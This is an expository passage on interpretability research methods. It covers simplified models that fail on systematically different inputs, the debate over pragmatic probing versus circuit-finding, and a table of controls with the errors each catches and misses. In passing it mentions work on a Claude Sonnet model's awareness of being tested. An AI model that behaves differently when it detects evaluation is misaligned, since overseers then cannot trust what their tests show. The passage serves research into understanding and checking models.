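An explanation can also fit the real network and still leave out something important. Dan Friedman and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on tasks such as matching brackets and completing code. The test data differed systematically from the training data, for example in how deeply the brackets were nested. They simplified the trained models by reducing the dimensions of their activations or grouping similar activations. The simplified models matched the originals well on familiar data but less well on the new structures.

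Suppose a model can track brackets nested 20 deep, but hardly any familiar examples go beyond ten. The directions that distinguish depths 11 to 20 contribute very little to the variation in those examples, so a method that keeps only the largest sources of variation will drop them. A circuit search that discards connections with small average effects can make the same mistake. New examples of the same kind won't reveal it, so researchers have to choose test inputs that differ systematically from the familiar ones and on which the full model still does well.

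### If a probe works, why look for a circuit?

Simple methods often do well in these comparisons. A practical objection is therefore that finding the circuit may not be worth the effort if a fitted probe predicts a model's behaviour well enough.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well. The team measures progress on proxy tasks that stand in for those problems. Nanda recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing and steering (adding a chosen direction to a model's activations), and developing complex ones only if these fail. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), he cited Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model's awareness of being tested, where simple steering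 was more effective than complex methods. The podcast host Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead because he sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

Some of the evidence on arithmetic supports this position, since entropy flagged doubtful sums at least as well as the digit circuit did.

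*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability has drawbacks that its simpler competitors avoid, so if the field judges everything by performance, it will keep the methods that beat those competitors, whether or not they produce understanding. A reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that nobody could have predicted how the most important breakthroughs, such as Newton's and Darwin's, would prove useful. That is a reason to fund some open-ended research, but it doesn't help decide whether a particular circuit is real.

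*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that a test of usefulness can also produce false explanations if it has no control. For example, a direction that steers a model well may work through a pathway that is normally dormant. That may be acceptable if the goal is only to steer the model, but it doesn't show what normally causes the behaviour.

If two behaviours depend on the same circuit, changing it to suppress one should alter the other in a particular way. A shared-circuit explanation can therefore be used to predict side effects on a behaviour even if nobody has collected data on it, which separately fitted probes can't do. Control alone doesn't justify the search for circuits, since steering with a fitted direction also gives control. Predicting side effects could itself be a proxy task, with the predictions written down before the intervention and compared with a simple baseline,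 such as the similarity between the two tasks' prompts. If the circuit-based predictions were no more accurate than that baseline, the pragmatic objection to searching for circuits would be hard to answer.

No control in this section is enough alone, because each leaves some errors undetected.

| Control | Error it catches | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Correction for the number of tests | Matches that arise by chance among many candidates | Large effects that a random network also shows |
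| Network with random weights | Findings that come from the text or the architecture | Learned information that the model doesn't use |
| Control task with random labels | A probe that learns the task by itself | Information that was already in the word vectors, or that the model doesn't use |
| Autoencoder with random directions | Scores that don't depend on learned features | Learned features that play no part in the behaviour |
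| Plain probe on raw activations | Credit for a complex method that adds nothing | A false cause that predicts well |
| Removing a direction's disconnected part | Many patches that work through a dormant pathway | The reverse error: it can reject a direction that the network does use |
| Replacing the whole state at the same place | Effects that the training objective has inflated | A wrong direction whose effect is no larger than the whole |
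| Random circuits of the same size | A circuit no better than an arbitrary selection | A wrong account of what each part does |
| Systematically different inputs | A simplified model that fits only familiar data | Rival explanations that also agree on the new inputs |
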